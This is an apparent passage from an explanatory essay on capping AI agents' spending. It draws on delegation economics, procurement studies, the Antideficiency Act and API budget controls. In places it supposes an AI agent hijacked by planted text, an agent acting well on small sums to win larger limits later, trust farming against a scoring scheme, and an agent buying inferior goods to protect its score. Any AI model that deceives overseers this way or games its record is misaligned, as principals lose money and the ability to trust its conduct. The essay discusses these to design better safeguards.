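The best cap is lower than the largest amount a job can need, so the principal knowingly underfunds the most expensive jobs. But a cap that is too tight can be worse than none. In this example, a $600 cap leaves the principal no better off than having no cap, and a lower one leaves the principal worse off. The best cap is $1,000 minus the bias. Once the bias reaches $500, the principal gains nothing from the agent's knowledge and may as well fix the amount at $500.

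A steady bias of $200 is a mild fault. Suppose instead that an attacker's planted text takes over the agent on one job in ten, and the agent then spends up to the cap on something worthless. The best cap falls from $800 to about $587. If this happens on one job in a hundred, the best cap is about $765. Even a small chance of complete failure is a reason to tighten the cap, and without a cap the loss on those jobs would have no limit.

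The principal needs to know the agent's bias to do this arithmetic, and usually doesn't know it. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, asks whether the principal should then offer a menu of terms and let agents with different biases choose among them. If large errors hurt the principal disproportionately, one cap for every agent is best, whatever the spread of biases. If large errors hurt less than that, a menu does better.

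The standard model also assumes that the agent is already informed. In *Benefiting from bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024), the agent starts out uninformed and can acquire information through effort. The best set of permitted decisions still has a cap, but it also excludes those around the decision the agent would have made without investigating. Forbidding that default gives the agent more reason to find out whether a larger or smaller amount is right. An AI agent that accepts the first quote it finds has a similar weakness, but requiring three quotes would be a simpler remedy than forbidding the middle price.

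A more serious limitation for purchasing is that, as Kleiner points out, the literature has mainly studied a single decision along one dimension. An agent that buys things chooses the seller, the product and the timing as well as the amount. A cap on the amount limits the cost of a bias in those other choices but doesn't reduce the bias.

### An account for small purchases and an audit for large ones

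*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extends the problem to a long series of spending decisions. A division manager comes across investment projects at random times, and only she sees when a project arrives and how good it is. She likes running a large division, so she values every dollar invested as much as some fraction of a dollar in pay, whatever the project returns. In Malenko's numerical example the fraction is a quarter. Headquarters cares about returns and does not observe them in the basic model, but it can pay for an audit to learn the truth about any project.

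Under certain conditions, the best arrangement for headquarters works as follows:

1. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account and tops it up over time. She invests from it at her own discretion, and each investment reduces the balance by what it costs.
2. Headquarters also sets a threshold for the size of a single project. If the manager thinks a project deserves more than that, she can send it to headquarters, which audits it.
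3. If the audit confirms her claim, headquarters pays for the whole project and leaves her account unchanged. If the audit contradicts her, headquarters empties the account.

The account gives the manager a reason to spend carefully, because a dollar she invests today is unavailable for later projects. Headquarters sets the rate at which it refills the account according to her impatience and the benefit she expects from projects that headquarters will fund directly. At that rate, she gains nothing by spending sooner or later than headquarters would like.

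This discipline becomes expensive when a project is large, because paying for the project would drain the account and force the manager to underfund good projects for some time afterwards. An audit costs the same whatever the project's size. If each unaudited dollar cost headquarters 5 cents in later underinvestment, a $200 audit would pay for itself on any project above $4,000. In Malenko's model, the cost of not auditing also rises with the quality of the project, and so with the investment it deserves, though not as a fixed share.

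The account and the audit threshold each make up for a weakness in the other. With only an account, one large, worthwhile project could leave the division short of money, while headquarters would have to pay to investigate every trivial purchase if it relied on audits alone. Headquarters should also fund audited projects separately from the manager's account. Once an audit has confirmed that a project deserves the money, charging the account for it would not make the manager more honest and would leave less for later projects. For the same reason, headquarters should audit a large project even when the account could cover it.

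A related model by Halac and a co-author supports the threshold for a single decision. The agent may act freely up to a limit or request a costly audit to go beyond it. This is best for the principal if audits are cheap enough. If they cost more, the principal may do better by auditing only intermediate actions, but it must be able to commit to sticking with a decision after the audit even when everyone can see it is inefficient. The threshold is better for principals who would give in at that point.

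Companies organise spending in much this way. Malenko cites a survey of 115 firms by Hoang and colleagues, in which 97 percent required central approval for investments above a formal threshold. The firms made an estimated 40 percent of their capital expenditure without such approval.

Rain's bakery has the same two parts, with $5,000 in the vault and an approval requirement for purchases above $1,500. But an equipment purchase that the owner approves would presumably come out of the same vault and leave less for flour. The owner could follow Malenko by adding the price of each large purchase to the vault after approving it.

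The account works less well for an AI agent than for Malenko's manager. An agent that does one task and stops has no later projects to save for, so the account is only a ceiling. Emptying the account after a bad purchase would stop further losses, but the prospect would not deter the agent beforehand. The principal can use the agent's instructions to give it a reason to save. If the agent has one budget for twenty jobs and instructions to complete as many as it can, overspending on the third job leaves less for the other seventeen. The agent has to see the balance and give the later jobs proper weight. Until the principal has evidence that it gives them that weight, the approval threshold should be lower than it would be for the manager.

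### What government buyers do with more discretion

The theory doesn't establish how large the bias is in practice. The best evidence comes from public procurement, where officials spend other people's money under detailed rules. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, involving 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers bought everyday supplies for public offices, and government auditors monitored them. The experiment randomly gave some officers more autonomy, which included cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents auditors could demand. Other officers received performance pay, some received both, and a control group received neither.

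Giving officers autonomy alone cut the prices they paid by about 9 percent without lowering quality. It helped most where the auditor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay had little effect on average and helped only where the auditor did not cause delays. The checks had been costing the government more than they saved, at least in the offices with the slowest auditors.

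Performance pay is irrelevant to an AI agent, but the finding about delay still applies. If the principal takes three days to approve a purchase, the agent may lose a good price however well it searched. The reason for the officers' improvement is less applicable. Officers with more autonomy spent more time on procurement, but an agent's effort depends on its instructions and compute budget, so a principal should not expect an agent to search harder because it has more freedom over purchases.

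Procurement thresholds provide a second kind of evidence, because the rules change abruptly at an arbitrary sum. *The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compares Italian public works just above and just below one such threshold. Buyers had to hold an open auction above the threshold, but below it they could more easily hold a restricted auction, which gave them some choice over which firms to invite. Projects close to the threshold should otherwise be alike, so a jump in outcomes there is probably due to the rule.

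Discretion made it more likely that the same firm would win repeatedly. The outcomes that Coviello and colleagues could observe did not get worse, and may have improved. The result held when they controlled for corruption, social capital and the efficiency of the courts in the buyer's region.

A firm that keeps winning contracts may be a reliable builder or a friend of the buyer, and the Italian outcomes fit the first explanation better. An AI agent has no friends to favour, but it can still keep returning to one seller because that seller's pages are easier for it to read or were written to influence agents. A principal who lets an agent choose suppliers freely should therefore track what share of the money goes to each one.

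*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril 2019) studied American federal contracts awarded between 2006 and 2016. Officers can buy using informal quotations if a contract is below a set value. Above that value, they must write an evaluation plan, score formal proposals and negotiate with the highest-rated firms, which involves much more paperwork and oversight. The government raised the threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal year 2011, so Carril could compare contracts awarded before and after the change.

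Contracts clustered just below the line in both periods. Carril estimates that raising the line added more than 4,000 contracts and $546 million in spending a year. The added spending was 9.1 percent of the total for contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. Some purchases had not been worth the effort under the stricter rules.

Carril also found that closely regulated contracts did worse on cost overruns, delays, renegotiations and terminations. These measures describe how a contract went rather than how good the product was, but they were correlated with service ratings in a sample of computing contracts.

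To explain the pattern, Carril built a model with two types of official. Aligned officials seek a good deal for the government, while misaligned ones overpay because they are corrupt or inefficient. Strict rules stop the overpaying but impose a compliance cost on everyone, which Carril estimates at $12,800 per contract on average. In the model, aligned officials handle over 82 percent of transactions, so strict rules mostly burden people who did not need them. By the model's estimate, the best threshold for the government is $345,000. The average compliance cost is about 13 percent of a $100,000 contract and less than 4 percent of a $345,000 one.

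This figure depends heavily on the setting. Molander (2014), in *Public Procurement in the European Union*, weighed average gains against average administrative costs in a sample of Swedish purchases and found a threshold of only 5,000 to 6,000 euros. Carril also notes a Hungarian study in which discretion made outcomes worse, and suggests that the share of misaligned officials explains why countries differ. Supporters of discretion may still want conditions on it. VoxEU's *Public procurement* suggests requirements for buyers' competence and integrity, and enough transparency for the regulator and the local community to hold them to account.

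Carril's two quantities, the compliance cost and the share of aligned agents, are the right ones for the principal of an AI agent to estimate, but the American estimates of them don't apply to AI agents. Software can fill in forms and collect quotes for very little, so the compliance cost is mostly the approver's time. This favors keeping automatic checks on payments of every size and reserving human approval for larger ones.

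The share of aligned agents is harder to interpret. Federal contracting involves more than 35,000 officers, and one officer's bad judgement does not spread to the rest. If a company runs fifty purchasing agents on the same language model, all fifty may make the same mistake at once. Even if 82 percent of an agent's purchases were sound, the principal could not assume that the bad ones would be scattered. The cap on the whole group of agents should therefore be tighter than their average record suggests.

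### Money that expires

How long a grant lasts affects how well an official spends it. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that American federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week of the rest of the year. Computing projects that began in that last week also received substantially lower quality ratings. Carril relies on this result when he counts an award at the very end of the year as a sign of a poor contract.

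An official who leaves money unspent loses it, and may also get a smaller budget next year. Letting the agency keep some of the money weakens the incentive to spend it all. The Justice Department, which could carry unused funds over for later computing needs, had a much smaller year-end spending rush. *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) works out the best rules for a two-period budget when the official may misuse money for private benefit. Under these rules, the organisation lets the official roll over a share of the unused funds, though not necessarily all of them, and in most cases audits only spending above some threshold.

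An AI agent loses nothing when its budget lapses, so it has no motive of its own to spend the remainder, but careless instructions can give it one. "You have $5,000 for supplies this month" could mean a limit or a target, and an agent that reads it as a target will look for more to buy. A principal can also recreate the official's problem by basing next month's limit on this month's spending while telling the agent to keep the shelves full at all times. An agent that works out the connection then has a reason to use up its allowance.

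Rollover is also less attractive for an AI agent's budget than for a public body's, because it raises the most the principal could lose in a month. If an agent with $5,000 a month spends nothing in January and February and keeps all of it, it can spend $15,000 in March. If it keeps half of each month's unused balance, March's limit is $8,750, and the limit never exceeds $10,000 however long the agent waits. Public bodies accept this build-up in return for less waste. A principal whose agent doesn't tend to spend leftover money before it lapses gains little from rollover and can usually let the money lapse.

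### Limits that rise with an agent's record

The right cap depends on how far the principal can trust the agent, so some designers propose starting low and raising the limit as the agent proves reliable. Malenko's model includes a version of this for when headquarters can see some of the results. A verifiable success adds to the manager's account and the lack of one reduces it.

*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) describes a scheme in which an AI agent's trust score determines its limits. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A "trust authority" scores each agent from 0 to 100. The score starts from the average of five measures: whether the agent's code has passed verification, its rate of successful payments, the consistency of its behaviour,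 its time in operation, and its history of anomalies. Each successful payment adds half a point, up to 30 points, and misconduct subtracts points.

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum time at the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | – |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | None |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 14 days |
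| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 30 days |

The obvious way to abuse such a scheme is what Sharif calls trust farming, which means making many small, legitimate payments to build up the score and then one large fraudulent payment. The waiting periods slow this down, but they add up to only 51 days. The scheme also flags any payment of more than five times the agent's historical average, but the only anomaly it requires to be blocked immediately is three or more payments in an hour that each exceed 85 percent of the limit. Five $40,000 payments would use up an L4 agent's daily allowance without triggering this block.

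Sharif accepts that a patient attacker could reach L4 after 60 days or more, but replies that running a legitimate operation for that long may cost more than the fraud would bring in. This reply is weak if the attacker uses the small payments to buy things they wanted anyway. It also fails if the attacker steals the credentials of an agent that has already earned its level, because the honest owner has paid to build the good record.

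Fraud aside, a good record on small payments is poor evidence about large ones. If an agent makes *n* payments without a failure, a standard statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, assuming failures are independent and the rate stays the same. Sixty clean payments, enough to earn all 30 bonus points, put the rate below about 5 percent. If a failure loses the whole payment, the expected loss could be as high as 50 cents on a $10 payment and $2,500 on a $50,000 one. The agent would need about 300,000 clean payments to bring the second figure down to 50 cents.

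The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Large purchases involve different sellers, longer contracts and more determined fraudsters, so an agent may never have faced the situations in which it would fail. An agent that pursues an aim of its own could also behave well while the sums are small because it expects larger ones later. And a new version of the underlying language model can suddenly change the agent's behaviour, so that much of its record describes different software. Code verification makes up only a fifth of the basic score.

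The definition of success also matters. Sharif's success rate covers payments that finish without an anomaly, a dispute or a reversal, so an agent that buys a hundred useless things from honest merchants would score very well. Malenko's manager gets a bonus to her account, on top of the regular top-ups, only when an investment has demonstrably paid off. Whether the spending paid off is much closer to what a principal wants to know, but it takes longer to find out.

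The two schemes also treat requests for more money differently. Malenko's manager loses nothing by honestly sending a large project to headquarters, and the scheme depends on this, because otherwise she would keep such projects to herself. Sharif's scheme deducts two points whenever the system blocks an agent's payment for exceeding the limit, whatever the reason for the attempt. An agent instructed to protect its score therefore has a reason to buy an inferior product priced under the limit. A principal can avoid this by letting the agent ask for approval without the request counting as a failed payment.

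Smaller increases in the limit would make the agent's record more informative. Sharif's limit per payment rises tenfold from L1 to L2, tenfold again to L3, and then fiftyfold. If the limit doubled each time, getting from $10 to $50,000 would take thirteen steps. If the principal counted only payments close to the old limit, the agent would have a record at each step of payments about half as large as the new maximum. This would expose an agent that becomes unreliable as purchases grow, but not one that is waiting for a particular sum, since that agent would pass every step before it. The principal's loss would then depend on the limit in force when the agent misbehaved.

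## Stopping the spending before the money is committed

A cap protects the principal only if something stops the agent from going over it. For American federal agencies, that is the purpose of the Antideficiency Act, which Congress began passing in parts in the nineteenth century to keep departments from spending a whole year's money in the first few months. The Act forbids officials to obligate or spend more than an appropriation, or to do either before Congress has made the appropriation. Because the Act covers obligations, an official can break it by signing a contract, long before any invoice arrives.

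The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances American exports, violated the Antideficiency Act in September 2019 when its board approved a $5 billion loan for a gas project in Mozambique. The board had expected to approve the loan in the next fiscal year. Congress had appropriated enough money, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that releases appropriations in portions, had not yet released enough of it. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) puts the violation at $4.884 billion. The Bank had not yet paid out any of the loan when it wrote to GAO about the violation in August 2024.

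### The Antideficiency Act in practice

Under OMB's *Requirements for Reporting Antideficiency Act Violations* (2025), an official must stay within the lowest of several limits: the amount in the account, the amount OMB has released, and any smaller share that the agency's own rules bring under the Act. Paying the bill for an unlawful obligation is a separate violation. Some commitments are unlawful because nobody can know their size in advance. For example, an official who agrees in a contract to cover another party's losses without limit violates the Act even if the losses turn out to be small.

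An official who exceeds a limit personally faces discipline, ranging from a written reprimand to suspension without pay or dismissal. An official convicted of exceeding a limit knowingly and willfully faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The agency must report every violation to the President, Congress and the Comptroller General. The report covers the cause, the amount, the positions of those responsible, any discipline, and the steps taken to prevent a repeat.

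Agencies sent GAO nine such reports in fiscal year 2025. The violations total about $6 billion, more than four-fifths of it from the Mozambique loan. That figure is the amount by which officials exceeded their authority, not the government's losses. The only discipline mentioned in GAO's summaries is verbal counselling for an Army National Guard official. In several other cases the responsible officials had left or retired. The Labor Department could not identify anyone responsible, and the Export-Import Bank considered no action necessary. In seven of the nine cases the agency found that nobody had broken the law knowingly and willfully, and the summaries of the other two do not mention intent.

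Reports can also arrive years late. The Labor Department reported in October 2024 that it had moved $498,095 into a grant programme in September 2017 without first notifying Congress. The count of nine also includes only violations that agencies reported. GAO's findings do not bind agencies, so OMB works out with the agency whether a violation has occurred. E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress* describes a case in which GAO could only make a conditional finding. The Energy Department had listed hundreds of millions of dollars in "enacted" funding for 2025 that did not match what Congress had provided for six offices. GAO said the department should report a violation if it had obligated or spent more than the appropriated amounts.

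The Act works partly by making officials worry about their own positions. An AI agent has no job to lose, so its principal depends much more on checks that run before money is spent. Two of the nine reports describe such checks failing. The Army National Guard's computer system for tracking bonuses was offline for a substantial part of fiscal years 2021 and 2022. Units in the states kept granting bonuses and exceeded the appropriations by $60 million in 2021 and $42 million in 2022. In the other case, a Defense Department payment office paid $372,876 in back pay for the Board of Veterans' Appeals before anyone had checked that the account could cover it. The Board now sets aside $1 million at the end of each year for such awards and plans to estimate each one before the payment office processes it.

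The principal of an AI agent can make the same two mistakes, by using a spending control that lets payments through when it cannot read the balance, or one that checks the balance only after the payment.

### Why running costs are hard to stop in time

When an agent buys something, the seller normally quotes a price first. A call to a language model has no fixed price, because nobody knows how many tokens the model will generate until it stops. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* gives this as the reason a user can exceed a limit, since a task may start under the limit and finish slightly above it.

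A single call usually costs little, but repeated calls can add up to a large loss, which only a cumulative cap can stop. Suppose an agent retries a failing step every ten seconds at five cents a time, which comes to $18 an hour. If the fault starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent will have spent $1,134.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects public reports of such overruns from a search of 21 software projects for building agents. Nearly all the projects had at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity) on GitHub, and each either offered a budget setting or had a user complaint about runaway costs. Khan searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. The rest are mainly gaps that the software's maintainers acknowledged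 and requests for budget features. In the most expensive confirmed case, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150.

Khan sorts all 110 entries, not just the 63 confirmed overruns, into eight groups by cause:

| Cause | Entries | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | The agent keeps repeating a step |
| Poor cost reporting | 22 | The operator cannot see the true spending |
| Growing context | 13 | Each call sends more text than the last |
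| Storage | 13 | Stored data multiplies the cost |
| No overall budget | 12 | The software has no working cap on total spending |
| Delegation | 11 | Several agents draw on the same budget |
| Ignored settings | 6 | A setting never reaches the model provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | One file adds a huge number of tokens |

Two people classified the entries independently, and Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.837 for a simple set of four labels, such as "fixed bug" and "feature request", but only 0.44 for the eight causes. Retry loops are therefore the largest group on one reading of the evidence, and another careful reader might assign many entries to different causes. The 0.837 does not directly support the figure of 63 either, because Khan's division into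 confirmed and unconfirmed cases does not correspond to the four labels.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in many independently built systems, but not how common they are, because Khan looked for projects with cost problems and has no count of the agents that ran without trouble. A second search of 20 popular projects, chosen without cost-related keywords, found relevant reports in 12, but only one person classified them. Khan also found no case in which somebody caught an overrun before any user had paid for it. This is to be expected from public complaints, since users whose caps worked have no reason to file one.

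### Alerts

The weakest way to apply a limit is to notify someone when spending reaches it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes alerts for software that calls the company's models directly. The alert sends a notification, but the software can keep making requests. Anthropic offers similar emails for each workspace, a section of a customer's account with its own access keys. With only an alert, the possible loss depends on how fast the agent spends and how soon a person reads the message and acts.

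Customers can mistake an alert for a cap. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an earlier explanation that requests continued as normal after a project used up its monthly budget. OpenAI now also offers a hard limit, but the customer has to switch on enforcement as well as enter a monthly amount.

An alert is most useful when it is set some way below a firm limit. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* describes one engineer's access key with a warning at $300 and a stop at $400. After the warning, the administrator can decide whether to raise the limit before the remaining $100 is spent.

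### Blocks after the limit

A block refuses new requests once recorded spending has reached the limit. OpenAI's hard limit can cover a whole organisation or one project. Once it is reached, requests fail until the next month or until somebody raises the limit. OpenAI warns that enforcement is "not instantaneous", so spending can end slightly above the limit. Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* says a customer can give a workspace a monthly limit below the organisation's own. The default workspace cannot have its own limit, so a company that wants a separate limit for an agent has to give the agent its own workspace.

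Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes the mechanism in more detail for a gateway that passes requests to several model providers. Before sending a request, the gateway checks the spending recorded so far against every rule that applies, but it records a request's cost only after the request has finished. As a result, Cloudflare says, "a burst of concurrent requests can briefly exceed the limit". The dollar amounts are also estimates based on token counts and list prices. Customers can have the gateway switch to a cheaper model at the limit instead of refusing requests. Total spending then keeps rising, though more slowly, unless the cheaper model also has a limit.

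The possible excess is easy to work out. If the budget is *B*, at most *k* requests run at once, and no request costs more than *m*, then

total spending < *B* + *k* × *m*.

With a budget of $100 and one request running at a time, each costing at most 80 cents, the total stays below $100.80. With 50 requests running at a time, it could come close to $140. These figures assume that the system records each cost as soon as the request ends, and any delay lets more requests through.

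*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, gives a live example of a compute budget for a single session. A research agent with a 10-cent budget stopped at 12 cents because the platform checks the total only between requests and lets the request that exceeds the budget finish. The two-cent overrun was 20 percent of that budget but would be 0.4 percent of a $5 one. The agent's files and conversation were preserved, and after Avilla raised the budget to $5, the agent finished the job at a total cost of $1.83. Used this way, the limit is an approval threshold as well as a ceiling. A developer has to attach the budget when creating the session and cannot restore it after removing it.

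Many developers instead limit the number of steps an agent may take. This is a poor substitute because one step can cost far more than another. Khan set a spending cap of about two cents on an agent caught in a retry loop, and tested step limits in three agent frameworks and two tools that add up the cost after each call. All five let the agent overspend in all 30 runs. In a related test with other models, spending under a step limit exceeded the cap by roughly fourteen times the cap's amount.

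### Reservations

A reservation sets money aside before the call, using the most the call could cost. The software goes through four steps:

1. It estimates the number of input tokens, adds the maximum number of output tokens it will allow, and multiplies each by its price.
2. If the result is more than the remaining budget, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise it subtracts the full amount from the budget and sends the request.
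4. When the call ends, it replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget.

Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. A call with 10,000 input tokens and at most 2,000 output tokens could cost up to six cents, three for input and three for output, so the software reserves six cents. If the model generates only 500 tokens, the call costs 3.75 cents and the software returns the other 2.25 cents to the budget.

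As long as no call costs more than its reservation,

money spent + money on hold ≤ *B*

at every moment, so the total can never exceed the budget. In Khan's two-cent test, software that reserved in advance stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. Those runs were nearly identical, because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's output, but a further 160 runs at several levels of randomness produced no violations either. The method does not need elaborate software. For a single agent, a four-line counter using the same estimates did just as well.

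The Antideficiency Act's rule against open-ended promises is directly useful for limiting what AI agents spend. A call with no maximum output commits an unknown amount of money, so the software should block it. An agent that signs a twelve-month contract should reserve the full year's price, and it should not be able to accept a contract with no maximum price.

### Prepaid balances

The principal can also pay in advance and let the agent draw on the balance. Anthropic sells prepaid credits for its models, and OpenAI returns a separate error when a customer's credits run out. Like the deposit in Rain's vault, a prepaid balance limits the loss even if every other setting is wrong, and the principal doesn't have to forecast what the agent will do. The balance no longer limits the loss if the account automatically buys more credits when it runs low.

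Even without automatic purchases, paying in advance does not guarantee that spending stops when the credit runs out. Some large ChatGPT customers buy a shared pool of credits, and by default OpenAI sets no limit on what they can use and owe after the pool is empty. A customer can set that limit to zero, which blocks new requests, but requests already in progress may still finish and leave a small negative balance. To prevent this, the seller would have to hold the money at the start of each request, as a hotel does with a guest's card.

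### Two requests for $4,000 at the same time

The difference between these designs is clearest when two requests arrive together. Suppose $5,000 remains and an agent starts two jobs that will each cost $4,000. Without a reservation:

1. The first job asks whether $4,000 is available. The balance is $5,000, so it starts.
2. The second job asks the same question a moment later. The first has not finished, the balance still reads $5,000, and the second job starts too.
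3. Both finish and the system records $8,000, which is $3,000 more than the principal had left.

With a reservation, the available balance falls to $1,000 when the first job starts, so the system refuses the second job's $4,000 request. If the first job costs only $3,600, the balance rises to $1,400, which is still too little for the second.

| Design | Jobs that run | Total cost | Balance afterwards |
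|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Both | $8,000 | −$3,000 |
| Block after the limit | Both | $8,000 | −$3,000 |
| Prepaid, charged at the end | Both | $8,000 | −$3,000 |
| Prepaid, held at the start | One | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Reservation | One | $4,000 | $1,000 |

The block does stop a third job that arrives after the first two have finished. But if ten jobs had started together, it would have allowed all ten, at a cost of $40,000.

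The system must check the balance and subtract the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise both jobs can read $5,000 before either subtracts anything, and the reservation won't prevent overspending. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the payments company ChainIT, describes the same problem with concurrent requests. In its design, the system places a hold in one indivisible step and only then issues a credential, which works once and only for that exact transaction.

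Khan tested this with three simultaneous model calls that cost 23 units each, against a budget of 60. When the software checked the budget without a lock and recorded the cost afterwards, all three calls ran and spent 69 units in all 30 trials. When a lock made the calls check and reserve one at a time, only one call ran, spending 23 units. The software had reserved 31 units for it, and the remaining 29 were too few to reserve another 31. Two calls would have cost only 46 units, so reserving more than each call's actual cost kept the software within budget but also blocked a call that the budget could have covered.

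### The price of reserving in advance

The more a reservation overestimates the cost, the more useful work it blocks. Khan's default method estimates input tokens from the length of the request, with a wide safety margin, and reserves about four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of very large overestimates raised the mean. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents would spend $500 a day and reserve about $3,000.

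Most of that money comes back when each call ends. Setting it aside is a real expense mainly for customers who prepay, since they have to keep extra cash in the account. But it affects every customer near the end of a budget. In a trial with a cap of five cents and 40 small tasks, Khan's software ran 22 tasks, refused 18, and stopped with almost a cent unspent, enough for about five more tasks at the average cost of those it had run.

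Better estimates take time or effort. A version that learns from earlier calls brought the median estimate down to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought it close to the actual cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay hardly matters at ten calls an hour but adds up at thousands.

It is harder to reserve enough money for a call to a reasoning model, which generates text before it answers. Providers charge for this text without showing all of it to the customer. Khan reports that the hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the usual limit on output does not cover it, so a call can cost more than its reservation. But whether the limit covers hidden text depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the max_tokens setting as a hard cap on everything the model generates in one request, including its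 thinking.

A customer can therefore reserve the full amount that max_tokens allows, but this can tie up much more money than the request uses. Anthropic recommends allowing at least 64,000 tokens when a model works at its highest effort settings. At $15 per million tokens, the customer would reserve at least 96 cents for each request. If the model generates 4,000 tokens, the output costs 6 cents, one-sixteenth of that amount. A lower max_tokens makes the reservation smaller but may cut the model off before it has finished.

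Reservations also depend on the provider reporting the full cost accurately. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, with an average excess of 13.9 percent across all sessions. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by an average of 138 percent. The software could not detect the overspending because its own records showed spending within the limit. Checking against the true bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to about 23 percent. Underreporting is more likely to come from faulty usage data than from fraud, since Khan's catalogue already includes four reports of missing or incorrect usage figures.

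### Telling the model its budget

All the controls so far operate outside the model. A principal can also tell the model how much it may use and let it plan accordingly. Anthropic's task budgets do this by showing the model a running count of the tokens it has left, so that it can prioritize and finish in an orderly way. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may go over it when stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing.

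The task budget's count is also a poor guide to spending because it includes each piece of text only once. Software that runs an agent commonly resends the whole conversation with each request, and the provider charges for it each time, though often at a discount for repeated text. In Anthropic's example, three requests use 19,000 tokens of the budget, but the customer sends about 20,800 tokens and the model generates 15,000, so the bill covers almost 36,000.

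An agent uses its budget better when it knows how much is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave agents a running count of their remaining tool calls. In one set of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to answer difficult questions by searching the web. It chose different strategies for large and small budgets when it had the count, but without the count it ran direct searches one after another, used up its calls and failed to find the answer.

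A more capable model is not necessarily much more aware of its budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) asked five leading agents to predict, at each step of a task, the least and the most they would still need to spend, and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's general ability and its budget awareness was only about 0.35. In a simple linear model, ability would therefore account for about 12 percent of the variance in budget awareness. A principal who upgrades to a stronger model should test its spending again.

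Training can make agents better at keeping to a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares ordinary training with training in which the reward depends on keeping to a budget. Ordinary training made the agents better at their tasks, but they still kept to budgets poorly. Agents trained with the budget in the reward complied more often, including with budgets of sizes they had not met in training. They also learned to save steps when they had few, for example by sending about 1.9 requests at a time to outside services when they had 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32.

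These gains are averages, but a spending ceiling has to hold in the worst case. An agent that keeps to its budget 95 times in 100 can still overspend by any amount in the other five. Prompt injection may also lead a model to disregard a budget figure in its context, but it does not change a check that runs outside the model.

Agents under an enforced cap are often also told about it, which makes it hard to tell whether the cap or the information changes their behaviour. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tries to separate the two effects in a placebo-controlled experiment with coding agents. The experiment independently varies whether a cap is in force and whether the agent is told about one, and repeats the same tasks under each condition. It measures the share of tasks solved, the tokens used, and how much the results vary from run to run. The most important comparison for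 a principal is between agents that know about an enforced cap and agents that are under the same cap without knowing it, because both groups have the same spending limit and any difference comes from the information.

A principal who uses both should tell the model a lower figure than the one the outside control enforces. If the model plans for 80,000 tokens and the system stops it at 100,000, it can run slightly over its plan and still finish a purchase or write up its results. The outside control must cover the whole task. The max_tokens setting limits each request separately, so thirty requests capped at 64,000 tokens each could use 1.92 million. Anthropic does not yet offer task budgets in Managed Agents, the service with the enforced session budget in Avilla's example, so a developer who wants both has to keep the running total in their own software.

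## Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent with a large task, the parent, often hands parts of it to sub-agents, which work at the same time and spend the same principal's money. A spending cap on the parent protects the principal only if the sub-agents' spending counts towards it. The US government has the same problem, because Congress appropriates money to a department and many separate offices then commit it.

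### How spending authority passes down

Most agencies cannot spend an appropriation until the President apportions it, which means approving a written plan for its use. OMB does this on the President's behalf. The agency then divides its apportionment into allotments for its units, and the units can divide those into suballotments. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* permits these divisions only within the limits of the apportionment.

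An apportionment is legally binding, according to OMB's *Section 120—Apportionment Process* (2025). The Export-Import Bank's Mozambique loan therefore violated the Antideficiency Act even though Congress had appropriated enough money. The U.S. Code applies the same rule to the smaller limits in an agency's own fund-control regulations, so each office can check its own limit without knowing what the others have spent. If every office stays within its share and the shares add up to no more than the appropriation, the agency stays within the appropriation.

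The U.S. Code also requires each agency to have a control system that can establish who was responsible for an overrun. Agencies must also work toward funding each operating unit from a single subdivision of an appropriation. Both rules suit sub-agents because an overrun is easier to trace if each sub-agent has its own log and draws on one balance.

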